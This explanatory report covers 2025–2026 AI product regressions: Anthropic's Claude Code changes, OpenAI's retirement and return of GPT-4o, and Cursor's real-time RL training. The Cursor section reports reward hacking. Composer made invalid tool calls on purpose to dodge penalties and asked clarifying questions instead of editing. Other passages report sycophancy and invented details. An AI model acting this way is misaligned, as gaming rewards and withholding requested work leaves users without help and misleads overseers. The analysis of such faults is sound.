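In its postmortem, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of the serving software from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch faults like the misrouting. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

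The character check should catch a Thai word in an English answer, but not a wrong English word or a wrong digit. Testing on live systems could be much more useful, depending on how Anthropic does it. If it sends test tasks through the router and averages the scores, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests will be lost in the noise. If it tests each group of servers separately, as OpenAI did with its hardware for Codex, about 256 tasks per group would be enough to detect the assumed gap between 80% and 70%. The test tasks would also have to be short, since the long-context servers might do well on the long requests they were built for.

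Anthropic still relies partly on users to notice faults. It learned of the compiler bug on Opus 3, an older model, from user reports eight days after reverting the same code for Haiku 3.5. A company that finds a fault in shared software could revert that software at once on every model that uses it. Anthropic eventually did this for Sonnet 4, without proof that the model was affected.

Another serving fault began on April 22, 2026. It lowered the quality of some answers that used structured outputs, a feature that makes a model reply in a fixed data format. Anthropic fixed it in just under ten hours, according to *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status record. This was far quicker than in 2025, but the fault was probably much easier to find because it affected only requests that used one feature.

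## Anthropic's Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become careless and forgetful. The faults of August and September 2025 had been in the serving stack, but these came from changes Anthropic had made to the harness and its settings. The changes also reached Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other developers use to build agents. In its postmortem of April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

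| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Reverted |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Fixed forward |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Reverted |

The effort and caching problems overlapped for twelve days. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three was in effect.

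### A lower default effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. The effort setting affects how much work Claude does as well as how long it thinks. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks its work more often before it returns to the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At lower effort, it is quicker to ask the user for information.

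In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it made users' allowances last longer. The company therefore knew it was giving up some quality when it made medium the default, and it explained the change in a dialog box. But a small average loss can include a larger loss on hard tasks, and some of the angriest complaints came from programmers doing complex work.

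Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the new medium default on the forum Hacker News, calling it a "sweet spot" for most users. He promised only to test a high default for business customers. One user replied that they hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic restored the high default for everyone on April 7. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, now defaults to one level above high.

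### How the caching change erased Claude's reasoning

Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with every request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. To avoid reprocessing it all, the server keeps a processed copy for an hour, a technique called prompt caching. The server can reuse this copy only up to the first point where the new request's text differs. At the Opus prices quoted in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), reading a million tokens from the cache costs $1.50, while writing them to it costs $18.75.

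If a user pauses for more than an hour, the cached copy of the conversation expires, and the server has to process the whole conversation again at the next message. On Hacker News, Cherny gave the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where the server has to write every token to the cache at once, using up a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic wanted to reduce this usage by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when the server had to reprocess everything anyway.

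Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting a session's earlier reasoning once the session had been idle for over an hour. With every later request, it had the API keep only the most recent block.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude to find out why a website's customers keep getting logged out. After two turns, the programmer takes a 70-minute lunch break, then sends turn 3. Claude finds that a shared time function is wrong but that the billing program depends on the error, so it leaves the function alone and writes a workaround. The programmer asks for a test in turn 4 and a general code cleanup in turn 5. The conversation is 100,000 tokens long at turn 3, and each turn adds 2,000. The costs below are for input only and assume that the server can't reuse any of the conversation after Claude Code deletes a block.

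| Turn | Earlier reasoning sent, as designed | Earlier reasoning sent, with the bug | Cost as designed | Cost with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Turn 2 | Turn 2 | $1.88 | $1.88 |
| 4 | Turns 2 and 3 | Turn 3 | $0.19 | $1.91 |
| 5 | Turns 2 to 4 | Turn 4 | $0.19 | $1.95 |

At turn 5 Claude can still see the files it opened, the workaround it wrote and everything the programmer said. But its reason for not touching the time function is gone, so it may correct the function while tidying the code, which would break the billing program. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness treated the message as a new turn and deleted even the reasoning behind the current step.

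The costs rise because the cached copy from the previous turn contains a block of reasoning that the new request leaves out, so the two no longer match. In this example, the server writes the whole conversation to the cache again on every turn, at about ten times the normal cost. Claude subscribers pay a fixed price for a limited allowance, and Anthropic believes these cache misses explain why many of them used up their allowance sooner than expected.

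They were probably not the only reason. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes how an outside developer recorded 17,610 requests between Claude Code and Anthropic's API from April 1 to 8. The developer listed eleven bugs in caching, context handling and usage limits, and found that Anthropic had fixed two of the caching bugs in an earlier release. Complaints also continued after April 10. Two days later, *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage* (cmaster11, 2026) drew a reply from Cherny, who began with the cost of returning to very long conversations after an hour, which exists even without a bug.

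### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the bug

The caching change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, and use by employees. Few tests would leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it for several turns. Such sessions are common among heavy users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had eleven of them open the day after the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

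Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. Anthropic was testing a different way of queuing messages on its internal servers, and it had changed how Claude Code displays thinking. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had.

Anthropic later ran its automated review tool on the faulty code. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code repositories, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.7 result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that these changes contained a bug, and it does not report how often the tool flags sound code.

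Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and the bug persisted for as long as the program kept running, so users presumably had to install the new version and restart. Those who kept sessions open for days were the most exposed to the bug and probably among the last to get the fix.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 writes more than Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers the extra length helpful on hard problems, but it uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test). The line also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The engineers found no regression on their chosen evaluations in several weeks of internal testing, and they released the line with Opus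 4.7 on April 16. The line also applied to the older models.

The engineers found the damage while investigating the wider complaints. They removed lines from the prompt one at a time, as xAI had done with Grok's, and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations than they had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

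If engineers run enough evaluations, one of them will show a drop by chance, and Anthropic has not published how many it ran or how many tasks they contained. Chance is a less likely explanation when both models show a drop. Anthropic also writes that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have been harmless in a different prompt. The company did not need to settle either question before acting, since removing one line was easy and the worst likely result was longer answers.

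Some users doubted that the old prompt had fully returned. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found instructions for Claude to be brief after the revert, and got better results with a script that countered them. But the user quoted general wording such as "short and concise", not the word limits, and that wording may have been in the prompt before April 16.

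### The analysis of 6,852 session files

The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In a complaint on the code-sharing site GitHub, Laurenzo wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and attached a long statistical report. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* points out that Claude itself wrote the report. According to the full text published by benvanik, Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed 6,852 session files that an engineer named Ben accumulated on four software projects between January 30 and April 1.

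The analysis covered 234,760 tool calls by Claude. Claude read 6.6 files per edit until February 12 and 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Ben interrupted Claude 0.9 times per thousand tool calls at first, 5.9 times in the middle of March, and 11.4 times from March 24, two days before the caching bug began. These counts are better evidence than a general impression that Claude had become lazy, and an agent working at lower effort would probably read less.

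But most of the decline came before any of the three changes in the postmortem. Claude's reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of February 16, and were at 2.5 in the week when Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the length limit. The symptoms are of the kind that Anthropic's three causes would produce, but their timing does not support InfoQ's finding that the two "align closely".

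The data has other weaknesses:

- The early period contains only about 1,160 edits, against more than 14,000 in each of the two periods that follow. Ben had also lost most of the January logs.
- Ben went from running one to three sessions at once in February to ten or more in March, on more projects. Each agent therefore probably got less supervision and different work.
- The analysis reports an 80-fold rise in API requests from February to March. But it counts 5,608 prompts in February and only 1,498 requests, although every prompt needs at least one. Many of February's requests are presumably missing.
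- Ben wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", adding each phrase after Claude had used it. The script's record of 173 catches after March 8 and none before is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change. The catches also add up to 149 when sorted by type and 176 when sorted by day.

According to the analysis, the cause was a reduction in Claude's thinking. bcherny replied that one piece of evidence for this had been misunderstood. Anthropic had begun to hide thinking from the screen, which also kept it out of the saved session files, but the model was still thinking. Hiding the thinking does not explain the fall in reads per edit, nor a two-thirds drop in estimated thinking that the analysis dated to late February, before the hiding began.

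Cherny attributed that drop to the lower effort setting and to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think at each turn. The effort setting was lowered too late to explain the drop. Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default for Opus 4.6 on February 9, which fits Ben's logs much better than the date of any change in the postmortem. But the new model arrived at around the same time and may have behaved differently for other reasons.

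Cherny then read five transcripts from another user and confirmed that every request had used high effort, yet on some turns Claude had not reasoned at all. On those turns it had invented a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, and it is unclear whether the company ruled it out or considered it a separate problem.

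Other measurements are harder to interpret. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) writes that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks and Opus 4.1 in 51%. The Veracode results are evidence that Claude often writes insecure code, but hardly any evidence of a decline.

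### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but as in 2025, its engineers could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possible explanation, that people had got used to Claude and were noticing faults they had once overlooked.

Anthropic's statements to users in the meantime angered them. When Axios asked about the complaints in mid-April, Anthropic referred it to a March 6 post by Cherny that explained how to change the effort setting. By the time Axios asked, Anthropic had already restored the high default and fixed the caching bug. Someone had also closed Laurenzo's complaint on GitHub, and Hacker News users asked why, since Cherny was telling people on the forum that adaptive thinking might be at fault. According to Nolan, several customers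 cancelled their subscriptions, and some accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" them.

Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, makes a more practical criticism in LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). He thinks the postmortem was good but came about seven weeks after the first change. During an incident, developers need notices on the status page and in the product, even before anyone knows the cause. Such a notice in March could have told users that Anthropic was investigating the complaints, and spared some of them from searching for mistakes in their own code. Early notice was more pressing for automated work, where later steps may build on a bad result before anyone notices it.

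As in 2025, users suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save computing power. The company denied it but told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* puts the availability of Anthropic's API at just 98.95% around that time.

All three changes would have reduced the number of tokens Anthropic had to process if they had worked as planned. That fits both the users' theory and Anthropic's explanation, since fewer tokens also mean shorter waits and longer-lasting allowances. The caching bug, at least, cannot have been a deliberate saving, because it made Anthropic's servers do more work.

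On April 23 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. This was sensible compensation for the caching bug, which had wasted people's allowances, but how much each subscriber gained depended on how much of their current allowance they happened to have used. The reset did nothing for customers who had already left or who paid by the token.

### New rules for prompts and releases

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and trace, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. It also plans to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code instead of a test version, and to give the review tool access to more repositories. Anthropic opened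 an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions.

Anthropic promised soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. More time alone would probably not have exposed the harm from the length limit, which had already gone through weeks of testing with the wrong evaluations. A gradual rollout would have been more useful against the caching bug, because engineers comparing users with and without the change would have seen token use jump in resumed sessions. But these safeguards apply only if somebody recognizes the risk in advance, and Anthropic had designed the caching change to improve efficiency.

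Later reports cover code review more than rollouts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code's own code, and that the program's developers said nobody had a complete mental model of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Such heavy review is consistent with what Anthropic promised in April, though the caching bug had also passed multiple reviews. Evidence of the soak periods and gradual rollouts is much harder to find. If they work, most users never receive the faulty change, so outsiders would learn of a success only if Anthropic described it.

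## GPT-5's replacement of GPT-4o and the return of the old model

The Claude Code changes made a product worse by Anthropic's own measurements, but in August 2025 OpenAI had to partly reverse a change that its measurements showed to be an improvement. It had replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* called the new model a "significant leap in intelligence" over all its earlier models, but many users considered it a regression. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

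### From removal to return

On August 7, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to GPT-5 and retired eight older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3, according to release notes that Willison quotes. Old conversations continued on GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to replace a crowded model menu with a single system whose router would choose for the user. 9to5Mac shows six models in the old menu.

Some customers got a transition period. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* reports that Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could still select older models for 60 days. Enterprise customers had about a week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, and API customers kept the old models for the time being. Free users and subscribers to Plus, the cheaper paid plan, got no transition period.

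OpenAI seems not to have expected much grief over GPT-4o. It had the model write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch presentation, as Wu recounts. When OpenAI staff answered questions on Reddit, the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to Lai's (2026) study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*.

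Altman relented on August 8, writing in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that Plus users could choose to keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage while considering how long to offer old models. On August 12, GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paid users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users did not get it back. For paid users, a new setting also added o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to the menu. Only Pro subscribers got GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of GPUs.

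GPT-5 remained the default model for paying users after GPT-4o returned. The release notes describe GPT-4o as back in the menu "by default", which means that paying users did not have to change a setting to see it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) incorrectly reports that OpenAI made GPT-4o their default model again.

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back quickly because it had never stopped running the model for API customers. It had to change the model menu and find enough servers for the returning users, but it did not have to redeploy retired weights.

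### The router on launch day

In his August 8 post, Altman also attributed some of the disappointment to a technical fault. The "autoswitcher", or router, had been broken for much of the previous day, and as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He did not describe the fault, but presumably the router was sending hard questions to the fast model instead of the one that reasons at length.

The old menu would have limited the damage, since anyone with a difficult problem could have picked o3. On launch day, only paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and they had to know the option existed. Many of the first comparisons between GPT-5 and the old models therefore involved a faulty system.

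OpenAI repaired the router and kept it. Altman promised to adjust when it chose the reasoning model, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to request more thinking. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, some users had suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive questions to cheap models, and paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests had at first dropped sharply. OpenAI raised this allowance to 3,000 messages a week.

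The router fault may explain many complaints about stupid answers on August 7, but not the complaints about GPT-5's manner, which continued after the repair. OpenAI accepted that users found the new model too reserved and professional. On August 15 it made GPT-5's default personality warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It reported no increase in sycophancy on its internal tests. OpenAI had no such tests for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April.

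OpenAI soon had to postpone another retirement, that of Standard Voice, ChatGPT's older speech feature. At the GPT-5 launch, it had planned to retire the feature after 30 days, but on September 9 it kept the feature running because it was "special to some folks".

### Workflows, tone and attachment

A model can score higher on tests and still be worse for some people's purposes. People who use a model for months learn which prompts work and what mistakes to expect, and a replacement makes some of that knowledge useless. In one post Lai collected, the owner of a creative business described working with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its removal without notice a huge blow. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction because it pointed out symbolism and irony without being asked. The user complained that GPT-5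 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read the story.

Many others missed the model as a companion more than as a tool. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model. Some people had given their chatbot a name and a shared history. One wrote, in a post that Lai quotes, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," meaning that even a better model would not be the same companion.

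Two studies measured how often people posting on X under #keep4o gave such reasons. Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half of the posts fit none of the study's categories.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited the model's style and response quality, and 28% argued that no available alternative was equivalent. Only 11% mentioned personalized support or a history of working together. Both studies therefore suggest that some users depended on the model for practical help, but that attachment was more prominent.

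Lai also asked why private disappointment became a protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights and consent more often than other posts did (28% against 15%). The share was 52% in posts with words like "forced", but there were only 31 of them. Part of this link may come from the way people write, because a complaint about being forced is already close to an argument about rights, even though the study's two word lists do not overlap. Still, the link fits what calmed some users down. One user in the Reddit comments still thought GPT-5 was a disaster but felt better after finding the older models in the settings.

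Neither study can show how many of ChatGPT's users felt this way. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, all of which had used a campaign hashtag. People also often exaggerate their feelings in public. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only its classification of the reasons, using one human coder on a sample of 200 posts.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, concludes that the models did not differ in empathy. Users who found GPT-5 colder may have been reacting to differences in phrasing or in how the models handled sensitive subjects, which can make a reply seem cold even when a clinician would rate it as equally empathetic.

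### The case against the old model's warmth

Some people thought OpenAI should not have brought GPT-4o back. The version that returned was probably close to the one OpenAI had restored in April 2025, which Altman had admitted was too sycophantic. Wu notes that OpenAI also counted a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025 an OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The post was later deleted.

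*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who took the protest as a warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to fight its removal. A developer may then be unable to withdraw a model it considers unsafe. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. But it would go too far to treat every objection as a symptom of emotional attachment, because the business owner who lost a working method could have made the same complaint about any tool.

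Users' accounts are hard to evaluate. Some wrote that GPT-4o had relieved their anxiety or depression, and losing it overnight may well have hurt them. But a person who has come to depend on a flattering model might report the same benefit. The people asking for GPT-4o in August had used it for months, so their preference was better informed than the thumbs-up clicks OpenAI had relied on in April, but it still could not show whether the model was good for them.

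As a compromise, OpenAI restored GPT-4o but kept it out of some of the conversations where people worried most about its warmth. On September 2 it announced that ChatGPT could send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Users objected when they noticed the switching later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switching happened one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

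From October 3, OpenAI sent such messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. Someone who paid for GPT-4o because it was comforting could therefore be talking to GPT-5 when they were most upset. This may have protected some people, but others felt that OpenAI had brought the model back in name while withholding what they valued about it. In 21% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions of this kind.

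### The router rollback of December 2025

OpenAI's second reversal concerned the router, which could automatically switch users to a reasoning model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, it ended this switching for Free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

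Automatic routing had greatly increased the use of reasoning. Shortly after the GPT-5 launch, Altman said the share of users who used reasoning models had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports these figures, drawing on reporting by Wired. Among several hundred million free users, an increase of six percentage points would be tens of millions of people. OpenAI has not published the share after the rollback, but it probably fell back towards the old level.

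OpenAI told Wired that Free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A person familiar with the matter gave a more specific reason: the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. A reasoning model can take minutes to answer, and users who expect instant replies may give up. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, and nobody has published the size of the effect.

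Even a large effect would not show that the answers were worse, since someone may leave because of the wait and never see the better answer.

The Decoder's main objection is that free users lost better answers without knowing it. OpenAI presented the change as a way to "maximize choice", but most people do not know that ChatGPT contains different models or which one suits their question, and the router had chosen for them. Fewer than 1% of free users had used reasoning when they had to select it themselves, which suggests that a menu option helps very few people. OpenAI could reply that many everyday questions do not need several minutes of reasoning, and that a router that makes people wait unnecessarily is a bad product. OpenAI has not disclosed how often the extra reasoning improved an answer, which readers would need to know to judge between these positions.

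The company also had a financial reason to make the change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggested that OpenAI was betting people would not notice. Reasoning models are expensive to run and free users bring in little money, so OpenAI probably welcomed the saving, whether or not it was the motive.

With the rollback, OpenAI also stopped transferring distressed free users to models meant to handle such conversations. It defended this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. The loss was probably limited, because OpenAI had already been sending many of these conversations to the then-current Instant model since October.

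### Retirement and protest

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI left GPT-5 in the menu for three months so that users could compare the two. GPT-4o also stayed until OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, with 15 days' notice, that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative ideation, and because they liked the model's warmth. It now considered the improved personality and tone settings of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 enough to meet their needs, and it gave no safety reason for the retirement.

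OpenAI added that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 launched, and 0.1% of that number is about 700,000 people. OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. If it included free users, who could not select GPT-4o, the share among people who had the choice was higher, though probably still small.

The original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, the model they had replaced. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued to run on related models.

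This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, even though posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement. One Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* described GPT-4o as a gateway into the world of AI, and others wrote of friends who had been "erased". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to make their own substitutes. In a press release, the #keep4o community accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and demanded renewed access, the release of the model's text-only weights and a signed public apology.

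API customers lost `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT, on February 17, 2026. They had more warning than chat users, since OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the notice to November 18, 2025. Older GPT-4o snapshots remained, but an OpenAI forum user objected in *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint* that none of them behaved like the version people had built on. OpenAI recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as a replacement but shut it down on July 23, so customers who took the advice had to move again.

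OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5 from the API about five weeks before it removes the last text snapshots of GPT-4o.

The campaign was still going in October 2026, shortly before OpenAI shut down the first GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal that a supporter called BlueBeba posted on October 7. The proposal asks OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o as an archive, without the training data or methods, so that the company would no longer have to run the model for anyone. Up to March, only 3.5% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand called for long-term preservation or independent use. Publishing the weights would give supporters a model that nobody could take away, but OpenAI could then no longer redirect a distressed user's messages to another model, or withdraw GPT-4o if it turned out to be doing harm.

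## Coding models updated several times a day

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, has replaced the models behind two of its features every few hours, whereas GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year before GPT-5 replaced it. Cursor trains each new version, or checkpoint, on how users responded to the previous one. A company that works this way always has a recent version to go back to, but that version may well have the same fault that prompted the rollback.

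Cursor appears to have published no account of rolling either model back to an older checkpoint. It has described two faults in its live training and fixed both by changing how it rewarded the model. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

### Rewards for Tab's suggestions

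Tab, the older of the two features, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement, more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on users' reactions.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

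$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward should withhold suggestions with a lower $p$. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it could lead to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter that hid suggestions with a score below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions. This makes the decision part of the model's weights, so it is harder to undo than a change to a filter's threshold.

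The training method is also why Cursor releases so many checkpoints. It uses the current model's actions and the rewards they earned to estimate how to change the weights. After an update, the existing data comes from the old model, so Cursor has to release the new one to users to collect more. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours, which is fast enough for 12 to 16 checkpoints a day.

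The Tab model this process produced made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. These figures compare the finished model with the old one, so they don't show whether any particular checkpoint along the way was an improvement.

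### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues pointed out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Cursor therefore added training on real sessions and released new checkpoints as often as every five hours. Users received them through "Auto", a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

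Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Its software turns users' behaviour into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights in response to those rewards.
4. Cursor runs its evaluations on the new checkpoint to look for significant regressions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
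5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

In an ordinary staged rollout, a developer can limit a new version to a small share of users for days. Cursor has a reason not to wait, because the longer it trains on data from an older checkpoint, the less that data matches the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that this mismatch makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

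In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. Cursor has not published how large the tests were or how many checkpoints produced the gains.

Such tests are much less useful for judging a single checkpoint. Suppose 10% of messages are dissatisfied follow-ups. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a 3.13% fall in that share takes about 147,000 messages in each group. If 20 checkpoints contributed equally to the fall, detecting the effect of any one of them would take about 59 million messages in each group. Cursor compares checkpoints in A/B tests to see which one users prefer, according to AI Engineer (2026), which summarizes a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. But it presumably gets clear results only for checkpoints that are far apart.

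It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle is still running. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, covers only other kinds of training.

### How Composer avoided penalties

Cursor at first discarded every training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided the risk of a negative reward. Training made failed attempts less likely and so made other outputs more likely, including invalid calls, which were not penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. It has not explained how it noticed the problem.

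The other fault was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model was never penalized for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking, however often the model asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. It does not say how many checkpoints had the fault, or whether the rate returned to its earlier level.

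The Tab model is similarly supposed to hold back some suggestions. But Tab makes its suggestions unprompted, whereas a programmer who tells an agent to change some code is waiting for the change.

Some obvious measurements would not have revealed these faults, or would even have improved because of them. Broken calls on tasks the model was going to fail anyway would barely change its score on a benchmark that counts solved tasks. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of "eager editing", which tests whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question. A model that hardly ever edits would score very well on it.

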